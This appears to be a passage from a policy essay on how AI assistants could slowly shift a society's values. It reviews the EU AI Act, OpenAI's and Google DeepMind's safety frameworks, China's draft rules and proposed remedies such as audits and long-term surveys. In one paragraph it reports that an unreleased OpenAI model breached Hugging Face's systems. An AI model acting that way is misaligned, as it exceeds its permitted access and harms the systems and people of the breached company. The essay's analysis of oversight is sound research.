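The Act protects children somewhat better. It separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and a regulator enforcing this ban needn't show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission notes that exploitative systems could help to shape children's values and beliefs, which is as close as the ban comes to addressing cohort replacement. But the ban still requires exploitation and significant harm, and an assistant that gives a twelve-year-old the same honest arguments it gives everyone else probably isn't exploiting her age.

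### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google DeepMind adds manipulation

AI companies also have their own safety frameworks, in which they list the dangerous abilities they will test for and describe what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI included persuasion until April 2025, when the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it and kept three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

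OpenAI explained that it would handle persuasion by other means, including the Model Spec (a public document about how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework's new criteria also make persuasion hard to include. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

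The assistant in the example would fail most of these tests. Researchers can measure the effect of one conversation but have no established way to measure the effect of ten years of them. A change in family duties is hard to express as a number of deaths or dollars. The harm isn't immediate, and it becomes impossible to remedy only if the new belief locks in, and by then tracking it would be of little use.

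In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that covering persuasion had been one of the first version's strengths, and that OpenAI had not even kept it among the "research categories" for less well understood risks. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, or deal with it through existing company guidelines.

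Of all these rules, the Model Spec fits the example best, because it says a model should not steer users towards an agenda of its own. But it is voluntary, and OpenAI can rewrite it. OpenAI also describes it as partly a target, and doesn't claim that its models already behave that way.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes changes to monitoring, security and alignment, but none that concern persuasion.

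Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI's removal. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

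This wording comes closer to covering the example than OpenAI's criteria do, because it includes beliefs as well as behaviour and allows for changes that build up over several interactions. But the framework classes manipulation as a risk of misuse, meaning that an outsider uses the model to do harm. In the example, the assistant's slant comes from the company that built it, so there is no misuse.

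Google DeepMind (2026) tests both how well a model changes minds and how often it tries to manipulate people. These tests compare people's attitudes before and after a session with the model, so they would miss an effect that takes years to build up.

The framework also recommends against very costly security for manipulative models, on the grounds that the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. This is sensible if people notice the change. In the example they might not, because opinions would change only slightly each year, and the people who ought to object would have been talking with the assistant too.

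Another provision, which could matter more, lets Google DeepMind consider that competing models are just as capable and have few safeguards when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, since its own release would then add little risk. If six companies reason this way about six assistants with the same slant, each can correctly conclude that its own release adds little risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

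### China's rules on human-like AI

China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services began as a draft that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published in December 2025. The draft banned emotional manipulation and required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It applied to services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, so it would cover a companion that argued about parents but probably not a plain assistant.

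The draft would also have required providers to train on data that reflect "core socialist values" and traditional Chinese culture. It would have restricted some ways of influencing people while making companies favour certain values. Such a rule would not prohibit a slow shift towards the values the state prefers, and might have been intended to encourage one.

### Training models to be truthful or even-handed

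In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes considers four kinds of countermeasure:

- Companies could avoid building very persuasive systems, and society could limit how long people spend with AI.
- Researchers could learn to tell manipulative systems from informative ones, so that governments could ban or label the manipulative ones.
- People could use other AI systems to filter what they read.
- People could learn critical thinking, or use tools that show whether they are talking with a human.

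Barnes is most hopeful about detection and filters. In her optimistic scenario, independent groups certify some AI systems as truthful, and most people use browser extensions that hide anything that doesn't come from a certified human or AI. She also wants companies to prohibit persuasive uses of their models and to avoid training on simple customer feedback.

A ban on persuasive uses could prevent conversations that lead people to abandon conspiracy theories, and it would do nothing about an assistant that nobody had instructed to persuade. Certification that covered only truthfulness wouldn't stop the assistant in the example either, because its arguments about parents are already accurate.

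Requiring even-handedness would address the example directly, because the assistant would have to present the other side. But people disagree about what counts as neutral. Someone has to decide which positions to include and how much weight to give each, and a fair summary of family duties might look very different in Stockholm than in Lagos.

Balance can also move opinion. Suppose that people rate their agreement with some moral claim at 90 on average, and an assistant presents the question as evenly split, which corresponds to 50. Someone who takes its word one time in ten would end up at

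0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 90 = 86.

That might be an improvement if the majority was wrong. But an even-handed assistant in 1800 would have set out the case for slavery beside the case against it, and reformers would have had good reason to complain. A rule against one-sided argument can suppress true and useful arguments, particularly new ones with few supporters. A strict rule of this kind would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which commits the company to "intellectual freedom" to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions.

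A reasonable compromise might be for assistants to present several sides by default and argue for one side when a user asks. The user would at least know she was hearing only one side. But people often ask leading questions without realizing it, so many would still hear mostly what they already believed.

Barnes herself doubts that truthfulness is a complete answer. She writes that even a careful attempt to ensure it could lock in our existing biases and assumptions. A reader of her essay added that this problem is worst in philosophy. Philosophers have no agreed standard for a correct answer, so nobody knows how to train a model to answer correctly. A company can easily train a model to persuade, though, because anyone can report whether an argument persuaded them.

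### Publishing instructions and keeping assistants independent

If companies had to publish the instructions they give their models, outsiders could spot a deliberate slant, such as an instruction to argue against family duties. Researchers used a public log in a similar way to date xAI's changes to Grok. But a slant can also come from training, in which case the published instructions might not mention family duties. Full publication could also help people get around a model's safeguards.

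Companies could instead put the same few hundred moral questions to every new version of a model and publish all the answers, so that anyone could see how they change from one version to the next. Outsiders would need to keep some of the questions secret, because a company might train its models to do well on a known list.

Another proposal is to keep several independent assistants in use, so that no single slant reaches everyone. But the number of companies can be a poor guide to the number of independent views. If the slants of n assistants all correlate with each other by r, then for the purpose of averaging them out they are worth only

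n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent assistants. With six assistants and a correlation of 0.2, this is 3. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 1.2, and even a hundred assistants would be worth less than 1.25. The correlations are invented, but studies have found that popular models lean in similar directions. If so, another competitor trained on much the same text would hardly help, while one trained differently might help a lot.

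Independence could prevent a common drift in beliefs but still leave a society split into camps. People may choose the assistant that agrees with them, as Republicans and Democrats already do to some extent on X.

### Surveying users and non-users for years

None of these measures would show whether a population's values were actually shifting. For that, researchers would need to question the same people every year, some of whom use AI and some of whom don't. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, each group needs roughly

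16 × (spread of opinions)² ÷ (difference)²

people. If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a 1-point difference requires 10,000 people in each group, and a 2-point difference requires 2,500. This would be a large survey but well within the means of a government or an AI company. OpenAI accepts a computing overhead of about 20% for its new safety monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

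Self-selection is a bigger problem than cost. People who avoid AI may differ from users in religion, age or distrust of companies, and the two groups' values might have drifted apart even without AI. Researchers could reduce self-selection by giving free subscriptions to randomly chosen people who don't yet pay for an assistant. But non-users also hear what AI tells their friends, so a comparison would miss any change that had already spread to both groups.

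A survey also can't show whether a shift is good. Hewitt and colleagues offer their comparison with deliberative polls partly to monitor this, but they warn against training models to match the polls.

The comparison would become less reliable over ten years. Citizens in a new deliberative poll would have used assistants for a decade and might bring the same slant to the discussion. Keeping the old poll results as the standard would mean treating the opinions of the 2020s as permanently correct.

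Barnes expects a point of no return, after which whoever controls the persuasive systems could also take over any effort to check them for truthfulness. That is a reason to start such efforts early. A more practical reason is that about half of American adults still don't use chatbots and can be compared with those who do, whereas non-users may be hard to find for a survey that begins in 2036.
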